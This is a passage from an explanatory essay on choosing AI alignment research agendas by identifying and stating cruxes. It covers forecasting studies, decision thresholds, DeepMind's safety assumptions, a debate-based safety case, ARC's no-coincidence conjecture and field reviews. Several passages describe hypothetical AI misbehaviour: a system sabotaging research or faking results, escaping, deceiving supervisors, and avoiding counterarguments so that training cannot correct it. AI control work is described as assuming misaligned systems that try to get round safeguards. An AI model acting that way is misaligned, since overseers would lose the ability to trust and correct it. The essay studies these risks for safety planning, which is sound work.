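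Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later questions they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The highest-scoring question asked whether AI systems would, by 2050, unintentionally kill more than a million people and a panel of experts would then find that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk. It scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

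The comparison is somewhat biased towards the interview questions. People on forecasting sites mostly write questions that interest them, and nobody had asked them to find good evidence about extinction. FRI also chose its interview questions partly because these same eight forecasters had scored them highly in the quick round, whereas it chose the others for their popularity. These differences don't obviously explain the whole ninefold gap, but they mean it isn't a clean measurement of the method.

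Individual scores are much less reliable than the overall gap. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing, and it averaged 3.55% of the maximum value. One forecaster gave this a 0.5% chance of happening, but would have raised his probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. The question had 25% of the maximum value for him, and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven forecasters. The 6.34% question also ranked where it did because of one forecaster's strong opinion. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

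The ranking also depended heavily on whom FRI asked. Eleven experts, who on average gave extinction a 16.8% chance, each rated some of the questions. Their favourite was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both generally capable and aligned. It scored 14.71% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters, whose average probability of extinction was 0.25%. The superforecasters may have thought that a world without aligned AI of this kind would probably be a world without such AI at all, which would be reassuring. (FRI also calculated each question's value of discrimination, the expected reduction in disagreement between two people.)

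The study's procedure is more useful to someone choosing a research agenda than its list of cruxes, because the questions in the longer survey were about harms, capabilities, investment and alignment in general, and none was about whether a particular agenda would work. But the procedure takes a lot of work. Experts were happy to be interviewed but less keen to rate questions afterwards, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. A single researcher could do a small version in an afternoon by naming three events that would change her agenda and estimating P(c) and P(U | c) for each.

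### Follow-ups and cheaper versions

Metaculus opened ten of the study's questions to public forecasting in August 2024 (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). The first questions in the longer survey are not due to resolve until 2030, so nobody can yet check whether the forecasters will change their minds as much as they said they would.

Dai and colleagues, some of whom work at FRI, avoided the wait by using prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. They gave eight language models 293 market questions. For each question, every model proposed a crux that would be settled within a 30-day window. They then compared the market price just before and after the answer to the crux came out. The score therefore measures how far beliefs moved, while FRI's forecasters predicted how far theirs would move.

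Markets move for other reasons too, so Dai and colleagues also measured what happened around randomly chosen times as a baseline. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat it, with the best model scoring 0.016 bits and the baseline 0.007. More capable models did propose better cruxes, and those cruxes helped other forecasters predict the final outcome, so the method may become useful as models improve. The method still can't be applied directly to most questions about alignment agendas, because they have no market and won't be settled in a month.

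*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. Models forecast 15 world events about 30 times each and 59 basketball games nine times each, and the paper then identified factual questions on which the forecasts took different sides. The cruxes the models had named beforehand matched these questions worse than a random shuffle would have. Lack of evidence doesn't explain the basketball result, because the models had read the same scouting reports that were used for the forecasts.

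Reber and colleagues compared forecasts even when their conclusions were the same, so some of their cruxes might not pass the formal test. But their result is a good reason not to rely only on asking a model for a list of cruxes. It would be better to have the model argue for a choice of agenda many times from scratch, and then look at which assumptions differ between the arguments for A and the arguments for B.

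### Are the numbers just invented?

One objection to this method is that its inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured the value of a research agenda, and the probabilities are not much more reliable. McCaslin and colleagues point out that there is little evidence that people can forecast accurately over decades, or make accurate conditional forecasts at all. Their forecasters often began with answers that were inconsistent with their own other answers. For example, someone who gives c a 30% chance, and U a 40% chance if c happens, must give U at least a 12% chance. The group's average probability of extinction also rose from 0.25% to 0.94% between two surveys less than a year apart, after two of the forecasters roughly quadrupled theirs.

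The objection is right that nobody should take point estimates such as "A is worth 5.5" seriously as measurements, but choosing between A and B requires much less. The threshold depends only on where B lies between A's failure and A's success. B is 3 units above A's failure, and the gap is 9 units, so the threshold is 1/3 and would stay there if the researcher multiplied all her values by a thousand. She can therefore skip the units and ask herself what chance of A succeeding would be as good as having B for certain. If her answer is about one in three, and she thinks the probability of c is between 45% and 80%, she should choose A and needn't decide where in that range it lies.

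She can also check which of her made-up numbers matter by varying each over a range she finds believable while keeping p at 0.5:

| Number varied | Range | Decision threshold | Best choice at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A if c is true | 8 to 20 | 43% to 16% | A throughout |
| Value of A if c is false | 0 to 2 | 40% to 25% | A throughout |
| Value of B | 3 to 6 | 22% to 56% | A, but B if it is worth more than 5.5 |

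She might have spent weeks estimating how much good agenda A would do if it succeeded. The table suggests that she should learn more about B instead. This result will probably be common, because researchers usually know least about the agenda they aren't working on.

Varying one number at a time can miss combinations of changes that would reverse the decision. If A were worth 8 or 0 and B were worth 5, the threshold would be 62.5% and she should choose B, though none of those changes alone would be enough to switch her choice. It is worth trying at least one case in which every number is moderately worse for the preferred agenda.

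Written numbers are also easier to criticise than a general feeling that A is promising. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests putting one's own probabilities into the structure of somebody else's model to see the result. A critic who does this with the two agendas may find that he agrees about c and disagrees only about B.

Researchers should be more cautious about ranking cruxes than about the choice itself. In the example, learning about c was worth six times as much as learning about the data sharing, so the ranking would hold even if the estimates were fairly inaccurate. If the two values had been 0.30 and 0.25, the researcher should have treated them as equal and started with whichever crux was easier to investigate.

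Thresholds help least with agendas that have a small chance of a very large payoff. Suppose agenda A's success could be worth anything from 10 to 10,000, as people sometimes say about research that might prevent a catastrophe. The threshold then runs from 33% down to 0.03%. A researcher who gives c a 2% chance should choose B if the payoff is 10 and A if it is 10,000. An experiment on c is unlikely to help her much, because her choice depends on the size of the payoff, which is the number she is least able to estimate.

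## Writing an agenda so that others can check its cruxes

A researcher who has ranked her cruxes knows what would make her switch agendas, but the people who fund or criticise her work usually have to guess. Chan, Lang and Jenner had to extract nine claims from Wentworth's posts before they could say which ones he had proved. An author can spare readers most of that work by writing a short entry for each of her top two or three cruxes.

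### A template for one crux

Take the researcher who is choosing between agenda A, a way to detect deception in today's models, and agenda B. Her entry needs seven things:

- The proposition, in words specific enough that people who disagree about it would score it the same way. "Interpretability will scale" is too vague. "Detectors developed on 2026 models will catch at least half of the deliberate deception by models that can do a month of research alone" is better, though she still has to define deliberate deception.
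- How the agenda depends on it. She should say whether all of A loses its point if the proposition is false, or only one project, and whether A has a second route to impact.
- Her probability, which can be a range. In the earlier example it was 50%.
- What would lower that probability, and roughly how far.
- Her decision threshold, which was one third.
- The date by which she expects evidence.
- What she would do if her probability fell below the threshold. "Move to agenda B" is an answer, and "reconsider" isn't.

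Critics can use the threshold to judge how strong an argument they need. If a critic's best objection would only lower the researcher's estimate from 50% to 40%, he can see that it wouldn't change her choice.

The date lets a lack of results count as evidence. Suppose she gives a convincing positive result by the end of 2028 a probability of 0.7 if the proposition is true and 0.1 if it is false. If 2028 ends without one, her probability for the proposition should fall from 0.5 to 0.25, which is below her threshold, so she should switch. Without a date, she could wait for the result indefinitely.

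### A list of assumptions

The simplest way to publish cruxes is to list the assumptions behind a plan, as Google DeepMind did in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper gives evidence for each of its five assumptions and explains how each one affects the plan, but it includes much less about what would follow if they were false.

| Assumption | Main evidence | What follows if it fails |
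|---|---|---|
| The current way of building AI continues | Computing power for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and could plausibly reach 10,000 times GPT-4's by 2030. No rival approach is close. | If progress stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but the danger also shrinks. If a new approach takes over, Google DeepMind would have to rethink the plan fundamentally. |
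| AI capability has no ceiling at the human level | Programs already beat the best people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures. Google DeepMind found no principled argument that progress would stop at human level. | Not stated |
| The timeline is uncertain | Forecasts differ widely, and past forecasts of technology have a poor record. | Not stated |
| Improvement may accelerate | Some economic models allow very fast growth once AI automates research. | Not stated |
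| Progress is approximately continuous | Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and average scores across many tasks rise fairly predictably with computing power. | Partly stated. Less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, until adequate protection becomes unaffordable. |

A reader can check a good deal of this. The argument for the first assumption has six separate claims, so a reader who doubts one can see what it supports. The continuity assumption is the closest to being testable. Google DeepMind can tolerate sudden improvements if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Its example of "too large" is a model that goes from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable in a single step, but it doesn't give a number for "too frequent".

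The assumptions about timelines and acceleration are harder to test because they are only claims that something is possible. Part of the evidence on acceleration comes from estimates of r, a ratio that measures the returns to research effort. In a simple model where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, runaway growth occurs if r is above 1. The estimate for computer chess was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median for four other areas of software was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Google DeepMind concludes that runaway growth is plausible but doesn't say what value of r would change that conclusion.

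Where the table says "not stated", a reader can often infer an answer from how Google DeepMind uses the assumption. The company leaves slow foundational research out of its plan because very capable AI might arrive by 2030, so anyone who became sure that such AI was decades away would lose that reason. If AI stopped at the human level, people could judge more of its work themselves and would need methods such as debate less.

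A short list can also leave out the most important assumption. The report's extended abstract lists only four assumptions and drops the one that AI will continue to be built in the current way, even though its failure could force a fundamental rethink. The plan for preventing misuse also relies on an assumption outside the official list, that dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models from centralised developers. If they came from combinations of parts that anyone could copy, a bad actor could rebuild a part without its safeguards, and blocking access to the original would achieve little. This assumption is more useful to a critic than most of the listed ones because it connects a possible fact about the world to a particular part of the plan.

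### A structured argument with gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical, slightly superhuman system that an AI company uses to do AI research in an offline datacentre. The system works on a question for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues want to show that the system won't sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

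Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

To illustrate the fourth claim, suppose the system takes 10,000 actions in a run and at most one in 1,000 is bad. The company should expect at most ten bad actions, so it is fairly safe if successful sabotage would take fifty. The argument only covers what alignment researchers call low-stakes settings, because the company would not be safe if one well-chosen action were enough.

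Buhl and colleagues draw this as a diagram that breaks each claim into smaller claims until it reaches evidence. They add "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. A reader can start at the conclusion and follow the lines down to where evidence is missing.

The largest gap is under the first claim. Training can only reinforce strategies that a system tries, so a system could avoid certain good counterarguments to stop training from reinforcing them. Ruling this out would require what the sketch calls exploration guarantees, which Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get. They also leave blank the evidence box for the claim that this is the main way training could go wrong, because that claim is mostly a hunch. They have only weak evidence, from a simpler kind of game, that ordinary training could find such good debaters in a realistic time.

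The second claim is difficult because nobody can check a superhuman system's answers directly. The sketch therefore compares the real debate with an imaginary one that follows every argument and counterargument to the end, with a simulated human judge ruling on each. The real debate has to reach the same answers as the imaginary one, and those answers have to be mostly true. Several premises here are still open:

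- Debaters can't win with flawed arguments that are too complicated for either side to fault. A new debate protocol might ensure this.
- The judges don't make systematic mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts.
- Small changes in the probabilities that debaters give to parts of an argument don't change the final answer. This premise, which they call stability, has the other blank evidence box.

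They also explain what depends on stability. Under the protocol they have in mind, an unstable question gets no answer, so debate would be less useful if many questions were unstable, but it wouldn't be less safe. An author filling in the template's second field should aim for that kind of detail.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They phrase its claims as true or false for presentation, but they say a real safety case should use probabilities.

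For someone choosing an agenda, the more important omission is the case for working on debate, since the diagram covers only the safety of one system. Buhl and colleagues admit that the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that earlier systems, in careful conditions, can do alignment research that helps with the later ones, or that researchers can extend the argument to higher stakes. Someone who rejected both hopes could accept every box in the diagram and still have little reason to work on debate.

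*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Those industries use safety cases to think about hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have tended to use them to justify a finished system at deployment. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which starts with training. But the sketch identifies three kinds of harm (sabotaged research, malicious code and the system's escape) and analyses only the first.

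### A formal conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has expressed one of its cruxes mathematically. Its work on heuristic arguments depends on the assumption that a neural network's behaviour has an explanation. Eric Neyman tried to make this assumption precise in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

Neyman starts from an informal principle of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of pi instead of 10%, there ought to be an explanation. A trained network is similarly surprising because it does far better on its training data than a random network would, and ARC believes something in its structure must explain this. Some researchers Neyman talked to shared this intuition and others didn't, and he found the informal version hard to argue about.

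Neyman's formal version is about reversible circuits, which turn a string of zeros and ones into another string of the same length and never give the same output for two different inputs. He builds a random one from many layers of small components, each of which scrambles three bits in a randomly chosen way. The whole circuit should then behave much like a random shuffle of all possible strings of that length.

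About a million 30-bit strings end in ten zeros. If a random shuffle maps 30-bit inputs to outputs, each of these inputs has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand of them should. The chance that none of them does is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

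Neyman conjectures that such a reason always exists and has a short description. In his version, a fast program called the verifier reads a circuit and a short hint, which he calls an advice string. Every circuit with the unlikely property has some hint that makes the verifier accept, while 99% of random circuits have none. "Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the hint's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The hint is meant to point out the structure behind the property, but it doesn't have to prove that the property holds, because the verifier may also accept a few circuits that lack it.

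Stating the conjecture precisely made mistakes easier to find. An earlier version was about circuits that always output 1, and a verifier could do well by trying a few random inputs, without any hint. Neyman changed the statement, and would change it again if somebody found a similar trick. The precise statement also gave outsiders something to work on. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. If that assumption holds, refuting any of the stronger versions would also refute the original.

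Neyman writes that ARC would like to know if the conjecture is false, because it might then lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change research direction. If the conjecture is true, finding a verifier that works would be a step towards a formal language for heuristic arguments. But he suspects that nobody could prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. Support for the conjecture would therefore have to come from a verifier that seems to work.

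Much of ARC's agenda would remain in doubt even if the conjecture were true. The conjecture is only that a short hint exists, while ARC has to find explanations, which could take far too long. The agenda might also still be viable if the conjecture is false. The conjecture covers every circuit with the property, however strange, so it could fail for some of them while trained networks still have explanations.

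### The template filled in

ARC's conjecture is a good test of the template because Neyman is unusually clear about what he believes and why it matters. In forum comments, two ARC researchers add some detail. Jacob Hilton wrote that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if it turned out not to be an outrageous coincidence for a random circuit to have the property. Neyman reported that in experiments, small circuits generated to have the property had very obvious structure, which is mild evidence for the conjecture.

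| Field | What ARC's researchers say | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | Every circuit with the unlikely property has a short hint that a fast verifier accepts, and 99% of random circuits have none. | The crux itself is that trained networks have full explanations. The conjecture is a formal stand-in for it. |
| Dependence | ARC's belief in explanations of networks follows from the general principle that surprising structure has a reason. | If explanations don't exist, the search for them fails. If they do, ARC still has to find them at a reasonable cost. |
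| Probability | No number, but they believe the conjecture. | Well above 50% |
| What would lower it | A disproof, or evidence that the property isn't surprising in random circuits | A disproof that uses only circuits very unlike trained networks should matter much less. |
| Threshold | None | Above zero, because ARC might move even if some doubt remained. The exact value depends on how good its next-best project is. |
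| Date | None | A disproof could come at any time and a proof may never come. ARC could set a review for 2027 and ask whether anyone has a plausible verifier. |
| What then | Possibly a new research direction | ARC would probably try to repair the conjecture first, since Neyman isn't attached to this wording. He doesn't name the new direction. |

The threshold is the hardest field for an outsider to fill in. ARC's researchers could do it in a few minutes, because they know what they would otherwise work on.

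An entry also needs its own date, because the beliefs behind an agenda can change. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC says it reoriented its work in 2025 around the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. That post replaces the conjecture with a semi-formal "matching sampling principle" as its statement of the belief behind the agenda. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives the current target as predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. A later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says that ARC's two most recent public accounts omit much of what ARC now considers central. A critic who refuted the 2025 conjecture would therefore have to check whether ARC still depended on it.

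### Saying what "alignment" means

Even a carefully written crux is of little use if the writer and the reader mean different things by "alignment". In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that the word covers at least three goals. Some researchers want systems that reliably do what their developers or users want. Others want to avoid systems whose use creates or worsens harmful social trends, and still others want to stop very capable future systems from taking over.

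These goals can conflict. A researcher who worries about misinformation wants models to make fewer things up. One who worries about takeover may object to this change unless it comes with other safeguards, because a more competent model that better understands its own situation might also be better at deceiving its overseers. Both could say their position supports alignment.

In its conference abstract, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* makes three requests to authors:

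- Distinguish alignment as an ideal from the proxy that an experiment measures. The debate sketch does this fairly well. It defines honesty as giving correct answers and lists as an open problem how far honesty leads to aligned actions.
- Be specific about where a harm or benefit comes from, as well as what it is. A facial recognition system may do harm because its training data left out darker-skinned people, or because the police use it against them. Better data would reduce the errors and might make the police use more effective.
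- State the non-technical commitments behind the chosen idea of alignment, such as how much weight to give speculative future harms compared with present ones.

The full paper keeps the first two of these requests and adds three recommendations: researchers should separate questions of policy from questions of scientific scope, acknowledge disagreements about method, and explain the different meanings of alignment to policymakers.

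Jha and colleagues argue convincingly that the goals can conflict, but they don't show how often or how badly. They accept that some work can serve more than one goal. For example, filtering training data may help against both takeover and social harm, with little loss of the capabilities that reliable systems need. They propose measuring how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase the capabilities a model would need for scheming. The result could well be a crux for someone choosing between these lines of work.

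They conclude too quickly that researchers who prefer other goals must find an AI takeover implausible, since almost nobody wants one. A researcher might find a takeover quite plausible and still work on something else, because she thinks current research can't prevent it or because she is much better at reducing bias. Anyone who assumed that her crux was the probability of takeover would be arguing with her about a question whose answer wouldn't change her priorities.

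### What it costs to publish a crux

An applicant who writes that her agenda has a 15% chance of success may lose a grant to a rival whose chances are no better but who gives no number. This disadvantage falls on whoever is candid first, so funders can remove most of it by asking every applicant to fill in the same seven fields. If funders don't ask, she can still show her entries privately to people whose criticism she wants.

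Publishing a threshold for abandoning an agenda could help or hurt a researcher's reputation. She will look bad if her probability falls below the threshold and she carries on. If she switches, she can show that she is doing what she said she would, whereas an unexplained switch may look like failure. The risk of looking bad gives researchers some incentive to choose stopping conditions that will never occur.

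An author who worries about false precision can publish a range instead of leaving out the number. If she gives a probability of 45% to 80%, readers can still see that she is some way above a threshold of one third. A formal statement can create false precision too. Neyman's conjecture is exact, but its connection to neural networks is informal, and he allows that it could be false for reasons unrelated to whether explanations exist. Critics could spend years on the conjecture and learn little about the crux.

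Entries also take time to write and keep up to date, but writing them may help the author understand her own plan better. Buhl and colleagues report that writing the sketch clarified their thinking and gave them research ideas, which became the basis of the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. This is their own judgment of their work, but it fits with Neyman's experience of finding flaws in his earlier formulations. Most researchers would probably gain from writing entries for the two or three beliefs that could realistically change their decision. Writing one for every assumption would take far longer and make the important ones harder to find.

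### Questions for a reader

A funder or critic who is judging a stated crux can ask:

- Would the author and a sceptic agree on whether the proposition had turned out true?
- Is the proposition about the thing that matters or about a proxy, such as a benchmark or a circuit? If it is a proxy, how could one be true and the other false?
- What would the author do if the proposition were false, and would that be better than carrying on with a weaker version of the plan?
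- Could the evidence the author names take the probability below the threshold?
- If the date passes and nothing has happened, does that count against the proposition?
- Does the plan rely on anything that the author's list leaves out?
- Does the author's latest work still depend on this belief?

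## Comparing several agendas side by side

A funder with entries for several agendas can put them in one table and look for beliefs that more than one agenda depends on. Two agendas can use quite different methods and still fail for the same reason, which is hard to notice when reading one research plan at a time.

### Building the table

The funder makes a table with agendas as rows and cruxes as columns, taking two or three cruxes from each agenda's entry. The funder then fills in every cell, including those where an agenda's authors never mentioned the crux. These cells are often the most useful, because nobody has thought about them yet.

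A researcher comparing agendas should phrase each crux so that both people who believe it and people who doubt it would accept the wording. For example, "People can explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal structure, at a cost developers would pay" is better than "Interpretability will finally get past toy examples", which contains a complaint about the field. The wording also has to stay the same for every agenda. If one cell of her table is about whether judges can follow a debate and another is about whether people can evaluate research by AI systems, she may count nearly the same belief twice.

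Each cell shows whether the agenda needs the crux to be true, needs it to be false, or keeps most of its value either way. The crux can still affect how valuable an agenda marked "either" is. For example, debate could work whether or not interpretability fails, but it would be worth more if interpretability failed, since developers would have fewer other ways to check a model.

The table below compares six agendas on four cruxes:

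- Today's design lasts: the first very dangerous AI systems will be neural networks trained in roughly today's way.
- Networks are explainable: people can explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal structure, at a cost developers would pay.
- People can judge: with suitable help, people can judge AI work that they could not have done themselves.
- AI helps in time: AI systems will do useful alignment research before they are too dangerous to use.

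The debate row follows the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and the heuristic explanations row follows Neyman's account of ARC's work. The other rows are based on Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them, so people who work on those agendas might well correct the answers. The last row is partly an inference from the agenda's goals.

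| Agenda | Today's design lasts | Networks are explainable | People can judge | AI helps in time | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mostly true | Either | True | Mostly true | Buhl and colleagues |
| Reverse engineering of networks (mechanistic interpretability) | True | True | Either | Either | Arb Research |
| Heuristic explanations (theory) | True | True | Either | Either | Neyman |
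| Agent foundations (theory) | Either | Either | Either | Either | Arb Research |
| High-actuation spaces (theory) | False | False | Either | Either | Arb Research |
| AI-run alignment research | Either | Either | True | True | Arb Research, partly inferred |

Debate gets "mostly true" in the first column because it needs systems that developers can train by rewarding them for winning arguments. A new design would also meet this requirement if it could be trained that way. Debate gets "mostly true" in the last column as well, because the case for working on it depends mostly on early systems helping to align later ones.

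High-actuation spaces is a small agenda, with somewhere between one and ten full-time researchers. They think later AI may run on something other than linear algebra on graphics processors, such as brain-like hardware, and that tools built for today's networks would then stop working. They also think a sufficiently complex mind can change its goals in ways no mechanistic description would predict. So they want to describe an AI system's goals in terms that don't depend on what the system is made of.

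### Reading the table

Reverse engineering and heuristic explanations match in every column of the table. The first relies on experiments and the second on mathematics, so they need different skills and lead to different kinds of publications, but both would suffer if networks turned out to have no explanation that is practical to produce. They could still differ on a crux that the table leaves out, or on what counts as an explanation.

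Debate and AI-run alignment research also depend on each other's cruxes. Both require that people can judge work beyond their own abilities. They overlap here because anyone who hands research over to AI systems will want something like debate to check it.

Agent foundations, which tries to work out what agents and goals are in general mathematical terms, has "either" in every column. The agenda must depend on some crux, so a row like this is a sign that the table lacks a column. The missing crux is probably whether people need a much deeper theory of intelligence before they can align a very capable system.

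The rows have to be fairly narrow. "Theory" would have been useless as a row, since the three theoretical agendas have different answers in the first column. "Interpretability" is also too broad. Arb Research separates reverse engineering from "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers apply lightweight tools to specific safety problems without trying to explain the whole network. Pragmatic researchers could continue even if complete explanations turned out to be impossible. A funder should split a row until it has one answer per column, then stop, because more rows make the table harder to read.

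Directly opposed agendas are less common than agendas that share a crux, but some are large. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work, "in some sense", on what it calls iterative alignment, which means nudging a model's behaviour by further training until it is good. It summarises the reasoning behind this work mainly as a list of about a dozen assumptions, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. AI control researchers, by contrast, assume that early transformative systems are misaligned and are actively trying to get round their safeguards, and look for ways to get useful work out of them anyway. If ordinary training reliably produces trustworthy systems, control will turn out to have been unnecessary.

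### Maps of hypotheses

People have tried to make this sort of comparison for years, mostly on a larger scale. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains a diagram connecting disputed hypotheses to the arguments, scenarios and research approaches they support. The diagram leaves out premises that most of the AI safety community accepted, for example that AI systems may be used where a failure would be catastrophic.

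They wrote each hypothesis as a question, which helps keep the wording neutral. One is "ML scales to AGI?", meaning whether the machine learning methods of the time would reach general human ability without fundamental changes. A reader who answers yes has a reason to work on the safety of current methods. A reader who isn't confident enough in a yes to commit to those methods might choose foundational research instead. Someone who does answer yes might also choose foundational research because they think alignment needs deep insights anyway, so scaling isn't a crux for them.

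Cottier and Shah also point out that research can change the answer to the scaling question, because the more workable ways people find to make scaled-up machine learning safe, the stronger the case that safe general AI can be built by scaling. By 2025, Google DeepMind was treating it as a well-supported assumption that AI would continue to be built in the current way, so the question divides researchers less than it did in 2019. The diagram has a separate question, "Deep insights needed?", which supplies the column that agent foundations was missing.

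The crux "Agentive AGI?" is whether the first AGI is best modeled as a single agent pursuing goals without limit. Cottier and Shah call it a strong crux for the aim of near-proof-level assurance, which is confidence almost as strong as a mathematical proof that a system is aligned. Someone who expects the first AGI to be a collection of separate services may be more willing to find and correct mistakes along the way. The diagram also has a "defer" option for people who think the idea of an agent is too confused for the question to be answered yet. A comparison table could use that option too, because a guess about a vague question adds no information.

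The arrows stand for evidence and loose relationships rather than steps in a proof, which is reasonable because few of these beliefs strictly imply each other. But this makes individual arrows hard to check. When a commenter asked why one arrow pointed where it did, Cottier answered a few months later that he could no longer be certain of the original reason. He had left out another possible arrow because the connection was too weak to justify the clutter. A funder can avoid forgetting her reasons by writing a sentence of explanation for each cell when she fills it in.

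Another commenter noticed that almost all the hypotheses were technical. None was about whether AI developers would be careful by default.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which began publishing in 2021, developed the diagram into a larger model. Its 2022 summary report described an early software version that could take probabilities for the hypotheses and calculate what followed from them. A model like this needs many probabilities. A yes-or-no hypothesis that depends on four others can require sixteen conditional probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and experts would disagree about most of them. The quantitative model doesn't seem to have become a common way to choose between agendas, and the main comparisons since then haven't used probabilities. A table with four columns and three possible answers is much cruder, but one person can fill it in and another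 can dispute the entries.

### Reviews of the whole field

Arb Research's review is the third in an annual series and mostly covers work from December 2024 to November 2025. A typical entry records:

- what the agenda is, and its "theory of change", which is the report's route to impact
- the general approach, such as engineering, cognitive science or mathematics
- the "target case", meaning how badly behaved an AI system the method is supposed to deal with
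- which of 13 standard alignment problems it would help with
- related agendas, some of the researchers, published critiques and funders
- an estimate of the number of full-time researchers, and the year's outputs

Of these fields, the target case is the closest to a crux. Debate and reverse engineering both aim at the worst case. Work on sparse autoencoders and similar tools aims at the average case, so it is less useful to someone who expects the first dangerous systems to hide their behavior. But no field covers what would make the researchers stop, or how likely they think they are to succeed. Readers have to extract the cruxes from the theory of change, which is easy for iterative alignment and nearly impossible for some other entries.

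The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), counts how many agendas address each of the 13 problems. Twenty-nine agendas address the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, and 26 address the problem that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors. Only three address the chance that somebody else will deploy an unsafe system first, partly because the reviewers left out policy work.

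Two agendas that target the same problem but have different cruxes are a good pair to fund, so a crowded problem isn't necessarily a reason to fund something else. Arb Research lists both debate and reverse engineering under the problem of fooled supervisors, but the two depend on different beliefs. If people turn out to be very bad at judging AI arguments, reverse engineering might still catch a model that deceives them.

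The counts also depend on the reviewers' classification of each agenda, which they describe as their best guess. For example, preventing a catastrophe may require plans that are too complicated for people to verify, and the reviewers found no agenda that addresses this problem, but another reviewer could easily have decided that debate does.

Some mistakes were simpler. AE Studio, a company with its own entry, found that the first version gave invented titles to three real outputs and listed a critique that doesn't seem to exist. The reviewers have since corrected the entry. Readers will probably miss errors like these when they don't already know the agenda, which is when they most need a review.

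### A matrix with proofs

In August 2026 Gunnar Zarncke, an independent alignment researcher, published a matrix that listed alignment agendas against open problems. He had read a complaint that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent systems, and wanted to know whether all the existing agendas together covered the problem. He tagged each cell with the kind of evidence the agenda had produced, such as theory, simulation or experiment.

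Zarncke then tried to reduce each open problem to a proposition that is true or false, and to work out which propositions depend on which. He had a language model write parts of this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Reducing the problems this way forced him to split some of them. For instance, he separated whether an AI system keeps accepting correction from whether the people or systems checking it are still independent.

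Zarncke's main example was debate. In his simplified version, a claim consists of basic facts joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the judge rules on one of the facts. The debate gives the right answer if the judge is always right, but a false claim can win if the judge makes a mistake about a fact that matters. Zarncke concluded that debate needs a separate assumption that nothing has compromised the judge.

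A commenter read the code and wrote that he did not see how this was a crux for anything. A judge who can rule correctly on every basic fact can quickly work out the whole claim without debaters. The proof of the result about mistaken judges covered only one example, in which both the judge and the verdict were wrong, though the result sounded general. Another theorem, whose name referred to debate and correction, seemed to be a trivial fact about whole numbers. The commenter was also suspicious of how often the code used axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof.

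Zarncke agreed with most of this. He wrote that the positive result restated the rules of the game and was not an alignment crux, that he should not have presented the other result as a general theorem, and that the second theorem's name was misleading. He defended the axioms as hypotheses for people to examine. The file on the debate game itself used no axioms.

The commenter was right, and the mistake is easy to repeat. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but the disputed beliefs are usually in the axioms themselves, or in the claim that a variable called "judge" represents actual judges. Researchers who work on debate agree that it can't work if the judge is wrong about everything, but they disagree about how often real judges go wrong and whether debaters can exploit those errors. Formal proof would be more useful where researchers already agree on what the terms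 mean and somebody may have made a mistake in the reasoning.

On 22 August Zarncke revised the matrix, the evidence table and the map of dependencies. He had earlier suggested a second look at coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. It had looked especially promising on the first map because it seemed to bypass five other cruxes. After the feedback he no longer considered it a separate route, so a funder who had relied on the first map would have been misled by how it was drawn.

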